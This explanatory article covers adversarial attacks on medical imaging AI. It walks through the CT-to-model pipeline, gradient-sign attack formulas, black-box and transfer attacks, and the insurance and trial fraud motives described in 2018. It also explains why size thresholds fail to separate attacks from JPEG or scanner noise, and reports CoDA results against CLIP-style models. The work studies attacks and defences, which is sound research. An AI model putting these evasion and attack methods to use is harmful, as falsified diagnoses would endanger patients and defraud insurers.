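# Adversarial perturbations that look like ordinary imaging artifacts, and why they are hard to detect in medical imaging

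## How a scan reaches an AI model, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberately chosen change to an input, usually small, that makes an AI model give a wrong answer. The input can be text, sound or billing codes, but much of the research concerns images. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, or a photograph of a retina or skin lesion, and the model's answer may be a diagnosis, a measurement or a draft report.

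Medical images go through many harmless changes before anyone reads them. Scanners add noise and streaks, reconstruction software smooths the image, and hospital systems rescale its brightness and size. An artifact is an image feature that comes from the equipment or processing rather than the patient's body. Some adversarial perturbations look like artifacts. The path of one abdominal CT slice from the detector to a model shows how this can happen.

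### From the detector to the archive

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient from many angles and measures how much of the beam gets through. Software then computes a cross-section from the measurements. The traditional method, filtered back projection, sharpens each measured profile and spreads it back across the image along the path the X-rays took. When few photons reach the detector, their count fluctuates, and the filter amplifies the fluctuation into grain and streaks, particularly along paths through the shoulders or pelvis (Qurashi, 2026, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). According to *Pros and Cons of Dual-Energy CT Systems*, bone absorbs the low-energy part of the beam first, which produces dark bands beside it, while very dense material can stop the beam almost completely and produce prominent streaks. The finished slice stores only a number for each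 pixel, with no record of how reliable the underlying measurements were.

Newer scanners often use neural networks to reconstruct or clean the image. The pictures look better, but Qurashi warns that at very low doses or strong settings these networks can suppress faint findings or generate structures that do not exist. They also change the texture of the noise. Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026), in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction*, scanned a test object at 12 dose levels on machines from two manufacturers because such methods may alter sharpness and noise texture depending on the dose, the vendor and the reconstruction settings. A diagnostic model trained on one kind of reconstruction may do worse on another, so a hospital that updates its scanner software can get new errors from its AI model even without an attack.

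The scanner saves the finished slice as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (National Electrical Manufacturers Association [NEMA], 2026) allows 12 to 16 bits for each CT pixel, and 12 bits give 4,096 possible values. A slope and an intercept stored in the file convert each pixel value to Hounsfield units (HU), the CT density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Twelve bits are sometimes too few, because titanium can reach 15,000 HU and some sharp reconstruction filters give values below −4,000. NEMA cautions that clipping such values to a 12-bit range can disrupt later analysis.

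The file may also not record how the image was processed. DICOM makes both the reconstruction filter label and the metal-artifact correction flag optional, and if the flag is missing, the scanner may or may not have applied the correction. Someone who finds an odd texture in a slice therefore cannot always look up what produced it. Images also differ by manufacturer. *RIQE* (2026), which develops a quality score for CT images, describes a collection in which GE scanners fill the area outside the scanned circle, 21.3% of every slice, with the value −3024, while Siemens scanners do not.

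### From the archive to the model

Neither a screen nor most models can use thousands of brightness values at once, so software picks a range of HU, called a window, and maps it onto 256 grey levels. Under NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), everything below the window becomes the darkest level, everything above it becomes the brightest, and values in between follow a straight line. A window that covers all 4,096 values puts about 16 neighbouring values into each grey level, so small differences in density disappear. A narrow window keeps small differences within its range but loses all differences outside it. With a common soft-tissue setting (centre 40, width 400), everything under −160 HU turns black, including nearly all of the lung.

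Model builders do not agree on which window to use. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) notes that the choice varies widely even within one task, outlining liver tumours, although its own experiments favoured a narrow range suited to the task. Two recent systems avoid choosing a single window by putting three into the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one, an open-weight vision-language model, which takes images and text together and whose weights anyone can download. *SliceWorld* (2026) presents the other, a model that writes CT reports. The last column below is each range divided by 255.

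| System | Channel | Range kept (HU) | HU per grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* | Red | −1024 to 1024 | 8.0 |
| | Green | −135 to 215 | 1.4 |
| | Blue | 0 to 80 | 0.3 |
| *SliceWorld* | Red | −1350 to 150 | 5.9 |
| | Green | −160 to 240 | 1.6 |
| | Blue | −350 to 1150 | 5.9 |

The next step is resizing. A CT slice often measures 512 × 512 pixels. SliceWorld averages it down to 224 × 224, about a fifth as many pixels, which blurs small structures and can erase the smallest. MedGemma 1.5 enlarges slices to 896 × 896, so many of its input pixels are interpolated between measured ones. It also accepts at most 85 slices per query. If a study has more, the software samples slices at equal intervals and leaves out the others.

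The image may be compressed before or after this. Lossless formats such as PNG preserve every pixel value, but an image shared through a screenshot, a slide or a web upload has often been saved as a JPEG. JPEG compression discards fine detail block by block and can leave faint block edges and ripples around sharp boundaries.

Finally, the model's encoder, a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of internal vectors. MedGemma 1.5 turns the roughly 2.4 million pixel values in each slice into 256 vectors, so a scan of 85 slices becomes 21,760 vectors. The encoder keeps the information it learned to use in training, which may not match what a radiologist looks at. A pattern too faint for a person to see can still change the vectors.

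### The radiologist and the model receive different copies

The path just described is only one of the routes a scan can take. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes a working example, a liver-screening tool in a multi-hospital system in the United States. Scanners send studies to the PACS, the hospital's image archive. Once the technologist marks a study complete, the archive side selects the relevant series and sends a copy to a cloud server, where the AI runs. Coloured outlines of the liver and spleen go back to the PACS for the radiologist to check, and the measurements go into the reporting software. Over 60 days the server processed 991 studies, taking 2.8 minutes each on average. It deletes its copy of the images after a week.

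Installations differ in where the AI software gets its images. In the study protocol *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, which concerns blood clots in the lung, the software can take them from the archive, from a network router or directly from the scanner.

The radiologist opens the archived file on a workstation and can switch between lung, soft tissue and bone windows. The model gets the fixed windows its developers chose. If someone alters only the copy on its way to the model, the radiologist's ordinary view won't show the change. An alteration made before the two paths split reaches both, though the windows may make it visible in only one copy. The outlines that Chatterjee and colleagues send back let the radiologist see images from the server, but they are meant to confirm that the software found the liver, and a subtle change in pixel values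 could easily pass that check.

### What makes a change adversarial

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ (delta) for the difference between them. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that makes the model answer wrongly while staying within a limit:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget, is the most that any single pixel may change. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) give this as the usual definition in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, but note that researchers can measure the distance between two images in other ways.

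Studies often state ε in grey levels out of 255, but for CT one needs to know the window to interpret that number. Two grey levels equal 16 Hounsfield units (HU) in MedGemma's red channel and 0.6 HU in its blue channel, which is well below ordinary scanner noise. It also matters whether the attacker edits the model's input or the stored file. A CT file usually holds whole HU values, so the smallest possible edit is 1 HU. That edit changes a pixel within the blue window by about three grey levels, but rounding usually removes it in the red channel.

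How does an attacker find a harmful δ among so many possible ones? While a model trains, software computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It also computes a gradient, which gives the effect of each small adjustment on that loss. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. The simplest attack moves each pixel by the full budget in the worse direction. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write it this way:

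$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \, \ell(h(x), y)\right)$$

Here h(x) is the model's answer, y the correct one, ℓ the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels; "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient value. Random noise raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel. This attack changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so effects that are small at each pixel add up over hundreds of thousands of them. Stronger attacks repeat the step in smaller increments, each time clipping the result to stay within the budget.

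There is less agreement on why models are so sensitive. Dong and colleagues review two well-known explanations. The first is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, so many tiny changes can add up. The second is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label in the training data but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Both may well be true. Medical models seem to be more vulnerable than models for everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues needed smaller perturbations to fool them, and attributed this to the intricate texture of some medical images and to networks too large for the task.

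The formula requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the output. If the output includes a score, such as "pneumothorax, 83%", the attacker can try many variants and use the changes in the score to work towards a wrong answer without computing the true gradient. If the output is only "yes" or "no", the search usually takes far more attempts, because the answer changes only when an image crosses the model's decision boundary, so most variants reveal nothing. An attacker can avoid needing the target's weights or many queries by building the perturbation on a substitute model and relying on it to transfer to the target. Open-weight models may make this easier, because anyone can study the public model from which a private hospital product was fine-tuned.

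### The 2018 warning

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) brought the problem to medicine's attention with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained three classifiers on public data to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. On unaltered images, the classifiers were right 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of the time. With white-box access and a perturbation limit of ε = 0.02 (about five grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), accuracy fell to zero on all three, much worse than guessing, which means the attacker was controlling the answer. Perturbations transferred from a separately trained model of the same design reduced accuracy to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. Visible adversarial patches pasted onto the image brought accuracy below 10% even without access to the target's weights, while patches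 cut from real diseased or healthy images reduced it far less.

The paper's lasting contribution is probably its account of who would have a motive to cheat. A dermatologist paid per procedure could alter images so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery. A drug company could alter the tumour measurements that decide a trial. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to reduce the number of operations it must cover. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that submitting another patient's scan risks discovery, since X-rays and retinal images are nearly as individual as fingerprints, but a perturbation leaves the patient's own anatomy in place. They added that a cheat could choose borderline cases, where specialists already disagree and a reviewer would find neither answer strange.

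The targets in this early work were single-purpose classifiers adapted from a network for everyday photographs, and the fraud scenarios were explicitly hypothetical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only just authorised the first system to diagnose without a clinician's input. By December 2023, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, the agency had cleared 692 medical AI algorithms, 531 of them for radiology. The motives for an attack remain, and there are now many more systems to attack.

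### Three ways to be hard to notice

Finlayson and colleagues called their small perturbations imperceptible, judging by eye. Later work often claims instead that an altered image is "clinically plausible", meaning that it looks like an image routine practice could have produced. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) change an image's shading, window, tone, size and compression, as hospitals do every day, and use a model's scores to search for the combination that makes the model fail. In many cases, a viewer could see the difference by comparing the result with the original. To keep the altered image plausible, they require a minimum structural similarity index (SSIM), with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.80. SSIM compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. This test is convenient but indirect, because SSIM measures resemblance to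 the original image, not whether a radiologist would accept the altered one as normal.

A perturbation can be invisible to a person, or visible but ordinary-looking. Neither implies that it is undetectable, though people often assume so. That much stronger property requires the altered images to be statistically indistinguishable from benign ones, so that no program could separate them better than chance.

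Researchers test this with detectors, programs that give each image a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of manipulated images flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated images flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random manipulated image scores higher than a random unmanipulated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC may still be impractical. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 991 studies in Chatterjee and colleagues' two-month period would have produced about 50 false alarms even if none had been manipulated.

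Ma and colleagues made perturbations too small to see, but simple detectors that used the target network's internal features still separated altered from clean images with an AUC above 0.98 on all three of their datasets. They attributed this to the perturbations disturbing wide areas outside the lesion. However, the clean images came from the same public datasets as the altered ones, and a hospital's images are more varied. For example, GE's padding would let a trivial program tell GE slices from Siemens slices perfectly, so a detector built only on Siemens data could flag every GE scan as altered.

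## Why the size of a change does not reveal an attack

Measuring how much an image has changed can't separate adversarial perturbations from routine processing, because routine processing often changes an image more than a successful attack does. This would be true even if a hospital had the untouched original and could measure the change at every pixel. In practice, whoever receives an image rarely has the original to compare it with.

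### Noise in a routine CT scan

Schuppert, Rahn and colleagues (2025) measured the noise in CT scans in *Performance of a Deep Learning Reconstruction Method on Clinical Chest–Abdomen–Pelvis Scans*. They reconstructed the raw data from 98 routine examinations in five ways, using filtered back projection, an iterative method that refines the image in repeated passes, and three settings of a neural network. Two radiologists placed small circles in the liver and nine other structures and recorded the standard deviation of the pixel values inside each circle. The last column below converts the liver results into grey levels, each covering about 1.6 HU in the common 400 HU soft-tissue window.

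| Reconstruction | Liver noise (HU) | Liver noise (grey levels, 400 HU window) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Neural network, "sharper" | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| Neural network, "standard" | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Iterative | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Neural network, "smoother" | 5.5 | 3.5 |

An attack with a budget of ε = 1/255 changes no pixel by more than one grey level. Even in the smoothest of these images, if the noise follows a bell curve, more than three quarters of the liver pixels differ from the local average by more than that. *Evaluation of Abdominal CT Obtained Using a Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction Engine* reports similar noise in the liver, from about 10 to 26 HU depending on the reconstruction.

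Noise can count as a change to an image even though it is part of the original, because all five of Schuppert and colleagues' images of a patient come from the same measurements, and the choice between them is a software setting. Subtracting the smoothest version from the filtered back projection must leave a difference within the liver with a standard deviation of at least 26 HU on average (31.4 minus 5.5), or about 16 grey levels. Changing that setting therefore alters the liver at least 16 times as much as the attack could.

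### Rounding in a JPEG

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, which causes most of the loss. The JPEG standard includes an example table of step sizes for brightness. At quality 90, which most people would call high, the widely used libjpeg software scales that table down to a step of 3 for the lowest frequency and 20 for the highest.

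Rounding can move a weight by at most half a step, which is 1.5 for the lowest frequency and 10 for the highest. The lowest-frequency pattern spreads its error evenly over the block, and each pixel gets an eighth of it, or less than 0.2 grey levels. The highest-frequency pattern is strongest near the middle of the block, where an error of 10 moves some pixels by 2.4 grey levels. In the worst case, then, this one pattern already exceeds ε = 1/255 more than twofold, and there are 63 others. If the rounding errors are spread evenly within each step, the typical (root-mean-square) error per pixel is

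$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64}\frac{q_k^2}{12}} \approx 3.9 \text{ grey levels}$$

where q_k is the step for pattern k. This figure suits a finely textured image. In a smooth one, many of the fine patterns have weights close to zero to begin with, so rounding them to zero changes little and the error is smaller.

### How much loss radiologists accept

Radiology bodies have accepted lossy compression for years. The European Society of Radiology's *Usability of irreversible image compression in radiological imaging* (2011) compares the compression ratios that three national societies consider medically acceptable. A ratio of 10 means the compressed file is a tenth of the original size.

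| Examination | United Kingdom | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Mammogram | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Head CT | 5 | 8 to 12 | 5 |
| Chest CT | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| MRI | 5 | 24 | 7 |

Lossless compression alone makes a file two to three times smaller, so these ratios are less drastic than they sound. The societies' ratios still differ by a factor of three for chest X-rays and nearly five for MRI.

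The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* leaves the choice of compression ratio to a responsible physician rather than setting any limits. In practice, compression is acceptable if a human viewer cannot perceive the artifacts or if they are too faint to interfere with interpretation. The same document describes stricter rules from the FDA, which does not allow lossy compression of digital mammograms for storage, transmission or final interpretation. When any type of image has undergone lossy compression, the FDA requires the display to include a message stating this and the approximate ratio.

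All of this guidance is meant for human readers, and there is less evidence about software. In 2011 the European Society of Radiology warned that, according to preliminary results, compression could significantly influence computer-aided detection, the older generation of programs that mark suspicious spots. The SSK, Germany's radiation protection commission, cites studies in which compression at a ratio of 48 did not affect the lung nodule volumes such programs measured, but it calls the results controversial and takes a more conservative position. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024) reports reassuring results for networks that outline structures in 3D scans. On four datasets, the quality of their output held steady up to a ratio of about 20 and then fell rapidly. Those networks had trained on compressed images, which probably helped, but JPEG compression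 also had almost no effect on a public network trained on uncompressed data.

The European Society of Radiology prefers to judge compression by the error it causes rather than by the compression ratio. As a simple starting point, it suggests the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score that rises as two images get closer. It admits that PSNR tracks visual quality poorly, because adding a constant to every pixel sharply lowers the score while barely changing how the image looks. PSNR can also give a high score to an image altered by an attack. With ε = 1/255, an adversarially perturbed image scores at least 48 decibels against the original, while a finely textured image saved at JPEG quality 90 scores about 36, so a hospital that used PSNR to check image integrity would rate the attacked image as the better copy.

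### Attacks within a single grey level

In 2019, Ma and colleagues tested whether attacks that small work on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. Their classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, a standard design at the time, first trained on everyday photographs. The attacker had white-box access and only needed to cause any wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, at ε = 1/255.

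| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| Single step along the gradient's signs | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| Repeated smaller steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Since each task had two classes, random guessing would have been far more accurate than the attacked models. Ma and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish three and four chest conditions, and even smaller changes made these fail. At ε = 0.3/255, an attack that took repeated small steps reduced the four-class network's accuracy from 84.3% to 0.08%.

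An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change of 0.3 grey levels, because rounding to whole grey levels removes it. Such an attack works only on the finer-grained numbers that the model receives after preprocessing. The same may be true of some results in the table above. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1, and if they measured the budget on that scale, 1/255 is only half a grey level. The results show how sensitive the networks were, but an attacker who can edit only the stored file would probably need a somewhat larger budget.

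Ma and colleagues report that fooling a model for everyday photographs often takes a change larger than 8/255, but the gap between these models and medical ones is probably smaller than it looks. Their figure for photographs comes from attacks that try to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing any error, and photograph classifiers often have a thousand classes.

Ma and colleagues also looked for evidence of the two causes they proposed, intricate texture and oversized networks. For texture, they mapped the regions where small changes most affect a model's output. In some medical images these regions were much larger than in photographs, perhaps because texture makes the network respond to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. They considered texture only a partial explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too.

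Ma and colleagues thought the size of the networks mattered more. The intermediate patterns in the medical networks looked simpler than those for photographs, as if the networks had far more capacity than they needed. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose very steeply for medical images but stayed fairly flat for photographs. This fits their explanation, but plots around example images can't establish that network size is the cause. A more direct test would be to train smaller networks on the same images and see whether they resist attacks better.

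### A 2026 audit and its comparison with artifacts

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) explicitly link attacks to everyday artifacts. They tested DenseNet121, a network design common in chest X-ray research, with primary health centres in Nigeria in mind. They fine-tuned it on 600 X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then attacked it on 150 others with a single-step white-box method. At ε = 0.021, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. The model did worst on normal X-rays, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 42% and it classified 24 of the 50 as pneumonia.

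Gabriel and Yusuf call this budget imperceptible and place it well within the range of natural artifacts. They write that scanner calibration differences, JPEG compression and network transmission cause changes of comparable size, and infer that clinical AI "may already be operating in" its danger zone during routine use. However, they did not measure any of these artifacts. They cite two papers for the comparison, a survey of adversarial robustness in medical imaging and a paper on defending intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for break-ins.

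Their claim about size is still plausible, at least for JPEG. Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as 2.1% of the intensity range, which is about 5.4 grey levels, and the JPEG rounding error at quality 90 is about 3.9 grey levels in a textured image. They normalised the images before use, and if they applied ε after that step, the change was only about 1.2 grey levels. But they infer danger from size without testing that inference. They could have tested it by saving the same 150 X-rays as JPEGs, or adding random noise of 5.4 grey levels, and counting the errors.

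The budget of 0.021 is the smallest non-zero value of the 15 that Gabriel and Yusuf tried, not a threshold at which the model starts to fail. The model may well fail at much smaller budgets, as Ma and colleagues' networks did. The accuracy estimate at that budget is also rough because it comes from only 150 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. At twice the budget, the measured accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.0%.

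### Why equal size does not mean equal effect

The simplest possible model shows what the inference leaves out. Suppose a model multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results, and decides according to whether the total, written w·x, is above or below some threshold. A perturbation δ then shifts the score by w·δ. If the attacker may change every value by up to ε, the best choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative ones, each by the full ε. Every term then pushes the score the same way:

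$$w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Now keep the size the same but choose each plus or minus by tossing a coin. The average shift is zero, because the pushes mostly cancel. What remains is a random shift whose standard deviation is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$$

Both perturbations change every input by exactly ε, so any measure based only on the size of the changes gives them the same value. Yet the ratio of their effects, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, grows with the number of inputs, d. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is close to √(2d/π). A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, which gives a ratio of about 310.

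For example, suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.001 per grey level. An aligned change of one grey level shifts the score by about 120, while a random one typically shifts it by 0.39. To match the aligned change, the random one would have to change every pixel by about 310 grey levels, which is more than the whole scale from black to white.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where they argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' high non-linearity, but Goodfellow and his colleagues pointed out that a plain linear model is also vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

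Real networks also tolerate random noise much larger than the smallest successful attack. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that for a linear classifier with weights w, the uniform random noise needed to change the answer is larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor of about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on how often the noise must succeed. They extended the result to networks whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. Their formula accurately predicted how much noise was needed to change 1.5% of the answers of VGG-19, a deep network for photographs. For an image with 150,528 values, that noise is about 160 times the size of the smallest attack. They also found that most photographs kept their label when each value was stored with only 3 bits, although the distortion was obvious.

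High-quality JPEG compression has a similarly modest effect. Reich, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs*, found that saving photographs at quality 90 reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by 1.9%, from 79.0% without compression. They considered even this drop significant because recent gains in accuracy have been so small. But Ma and colleagues' attack changed pixels by less than JPEG rounding typically does, and it reduced the accuracy of the same type of network, trained on medical images, to almost zero.

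A size threshold cannot separate attacks from ordinary imaging changes. A threshold low enough to catch a change of one grey level will also flag nearly every JPEG and every scan from a scanner with new reconstruction software. Raising it enough to let those images through lets the attack through as well. The attack differs from ordinary changes in its direction relative to the model's gradient, which a measurement of size does not capture. Detectors that use the model's internal features, such as those Ma and colleagues tried, at least have a chance of detecting it.

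### Limits of the linear picture

The figure of 310 is only an illustration. The ratio depends on the weights and can range from 1, if the model uses a single input, to 388, if all the weights are equally strong. Many medical images are grey, and software copies the same values into all three colour channels. An attacker who edits the grey original controls only 50,176 values, and the ratio falls from 310 to about 179.

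A deeper problem is that neural networks aren't linear. Many of them divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly only within each one. If the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't. The path between them even crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. Ma and colleagues' results for skin images also suggest that the networks aren't linear. For a linear model, a single step along the gradient's signs is the best possible attack, so repeating it in smaller steps gains nothing. But repetition reduced accuracy from 30.0% to 0.4%, so the gradient must have changed along the way.

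In one rival explanation, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) attributes the problem to decision boundaries that tilt so that they pass close to the data. Whichever explanation is right, a size threshold still fails, because experiments on real networks found a large gap between the effects of chosen and random changes.

Real artifacts have structure, which violates the assumption that matters most in practice, that benign errors are independent from pixel to pixel, like coin tosses. CT noise has a texture that depends on the reconstruction, and JPEG errors follow the block grid and the content of the image. Franceschi and colleagues' analysis covers structured noise of this kind. The more the noise concentrates on patterns to which the model is sensitive, the less of it is needed to change the answer. Strong compression can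 cause errors without any attacker. Reich and colleagues saw the accuracy of one photograph classifier fall from about 83% to below 20% at very low JPEG quality. In a street scene saved at quality 20, a segmentation network mislabelled large areas, including the road, although the picture still looked much like the original. Benign artifacts of one to a few grey levels usually have little effect, but we can't assume they are always harmless.

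In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied a case between purely random and freely chosen perturbations. Their attacker can only combine m directions picked at random out of d. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation then needs about √(d/m) times the Euclidean length it would need with a free choice. With 1% of the directions available, or about 1,500 of the 150,528 in a 224 × 224 colour image, the factor is only 10. An attacker can therefore give up nearly all control over what the change looks like and still succeed with one that may be hard to see.

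## Two kinds of perturbation that resemble imaging artifacts

An attacker who doesn't need a perturbation to take a specific form can choose one that looks harmless. Researchers have shown two ways to do this. One is to run the image through ordinary operations, such as windowing and JPEG compression, with settings chosen to make the model fail. A change of window can shift pixels by dozens of grey levels and still look routine, because radiologists change windows all day. The other is to add a smooth pattern that can pass for uneven exposure or compression artifacts. The pattern can take almost any shape, but it must be faint enough to stay within a small limit on pixel changes.

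### Ordinary operations with badly chosen settings

CoDA, the attack by Chen and colleagues, has three stages that roughly follow an image through a hospital. The shading stage multiplies the image by a smooth brightness map, for example one that fades away from an off-centre bright spot. The remapping stage shifts and stretches the window, bends the brightness curve without reversing the order of dark and light, and reduces the number of grey levels. The delivery stage shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compresses it. The attack can use one, two or all three stages, always in this order, which gives seven combinations. Remapping has seven settings and delivery has two, so an attacker who uses both adjusts nine numbers, compared with up to 150,528 in a pixel attack on a 224 × 224 colour image.

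The targets are CLIP-style models, named after a model OpenAI published in 2021. These models turn images and text into vectors and measure how well they match. To get a diagnosis, the user writes descriptions of a scan with and without the disease and picks the one that matches the image better. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model needs no training on that particular task. For each of the seven combinations, CoDA searches for settings that shift the gap between the two match scores towards the wrong diagnosis, and it keeps the most harmful of the seven results. The attacker therefore needs the scores and the correct diagnosis, but not the model's weights.

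### How much an SSIM limit allows

Without some limit, the search could simply turn the image black, so CoDA requires a minimum SSIM between the altered image and the original. For a small patch u of the original and the matching patch v of the altered image, SSIM is the product of two fractions:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_u m_v + c_1}{m_u^2 + m_v^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\,s_{uv} + c_2}{s_u^2 + s_v^2 + c_2}$$

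Here m is a patch's mean brightness, s² its variance, s_uv the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fractions stable in dark or flat areas. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The score for an image is the average over all patches. Chen and colleagues compute it once over the whole image and once over the anatomy alone, because a large unchanged background can keep the whole-image score high even when the anatomy has changed. Both scores must reach 0.90 in the stricter test and 0.80 in the looser one.

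If an altered image fails the check, the software blends it with the original until it passes. Blending a change in shading or in the brightness curve produces a weaker change of the same kind. But no hospital system averages a compressed image with its uncompressed original, so some of CoDA's outputs only approximate what routine processing could produce.

SSIM is very tolerant of smooth changes. Suppose someone multiplies every pixel by a factor g. The mean and the covariance then scale with g and the variance with g², and if we ignore the constants, the formula reduces to

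$$\text{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2g}{1+g^2}\right)^2$$

This stays above 0.90 for g between about 0.72 and 1.39, and above 0.80 for g between about 0.62 and 1.62. Under the 0.90 limit, a pixel at grey level 200 could therefore drop to 144, a change of 56 grey levels. The attacks by Ma and colleagues needed a change of only about one grey level.

Fine noise lowers SSIM much more. If the pixels in a patch of smooth tissue have a standard deviation of 4 grey levels, adding independent noise of the same strength reduces SSIM to about 0.85, with the constants that most software uses. CoDA's stricter limit would accept a scan darkened by a quarter, but could reject one only because it was reconstructed with a noisier setting.

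The tolerance for darkening is defensible, since a radiologist can undo it with the window controls. Averaging is a bigger problem because it can mask severe damage to a small area. If SSIM fell to zero over 5% of the anatomy and stayed at 1 everywhere else, the average would still be 0.95, and many tumours cover less than 5%. A remapping that hid a faint lesion could therefore pass both tests. The model's answer would then be wrong according to the label, but the image would no longer show the disease, and a radiologist might well miss it too. To measure how often this happens, radiologists would have to read the altered images without having seen the originals. Chen and colleagues describe the images as largely readable, but they report only checks by AI models.

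### What CoDA did to four models

Chen and colleagues used 100 diseased and 100 normal images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and abdominal CT from trauma patients. They attacked four medical models: UniMed-CLIP, BMC-CLIP, Rad-CLIP and BioMed-CLIP, which was trained on about 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the stronger of their two search methods. The last column shows accuracy with the remapping stage alone, under the looser limit.

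| Model | Scan | Unaltered | CoDA, SSIM ≥ 0.90 | CoDA, SSIM ≥ 0.80 | Remapping only, SSIM ≥ 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | MRI | 81.5 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 57.0 |
| | X-ray | 64.0 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 33.0 |
| | CT | 57.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| UniMed-CLIP | MRI | 65.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.0 |
| | X-ray | 58.5 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 49.0 |
| | CT | 54.0 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 31.5 |
| BMC-CLIP | MRI | 78.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 61.5 |
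| | X-ray | 50.5 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 41.5 |
| | CT | 54.0 | 44.5 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Rad-CLIP | MRI | 93.0 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| | X-ray | 85.5 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| | CT | 50.0 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

Accuracy fell in every row, by an average of 21.5 percentage points under the stricter limit and 30.7 under the looser one. Tightening the limit therefore reduced the average drop by less than a third.

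Guessing gives 50% on a balanced set like this one, and with 200 images any score between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing. Four of the twelve scores on unaltered images are in that range, including three of the four for CT, so the attack had little accuracy to remove in those cases. UniMed-CLIP's fall from 54.0% to 8.5% on CT, the most dramatic-looking result in the table, shows that an attacker can steer a model whose answers were already worthless.

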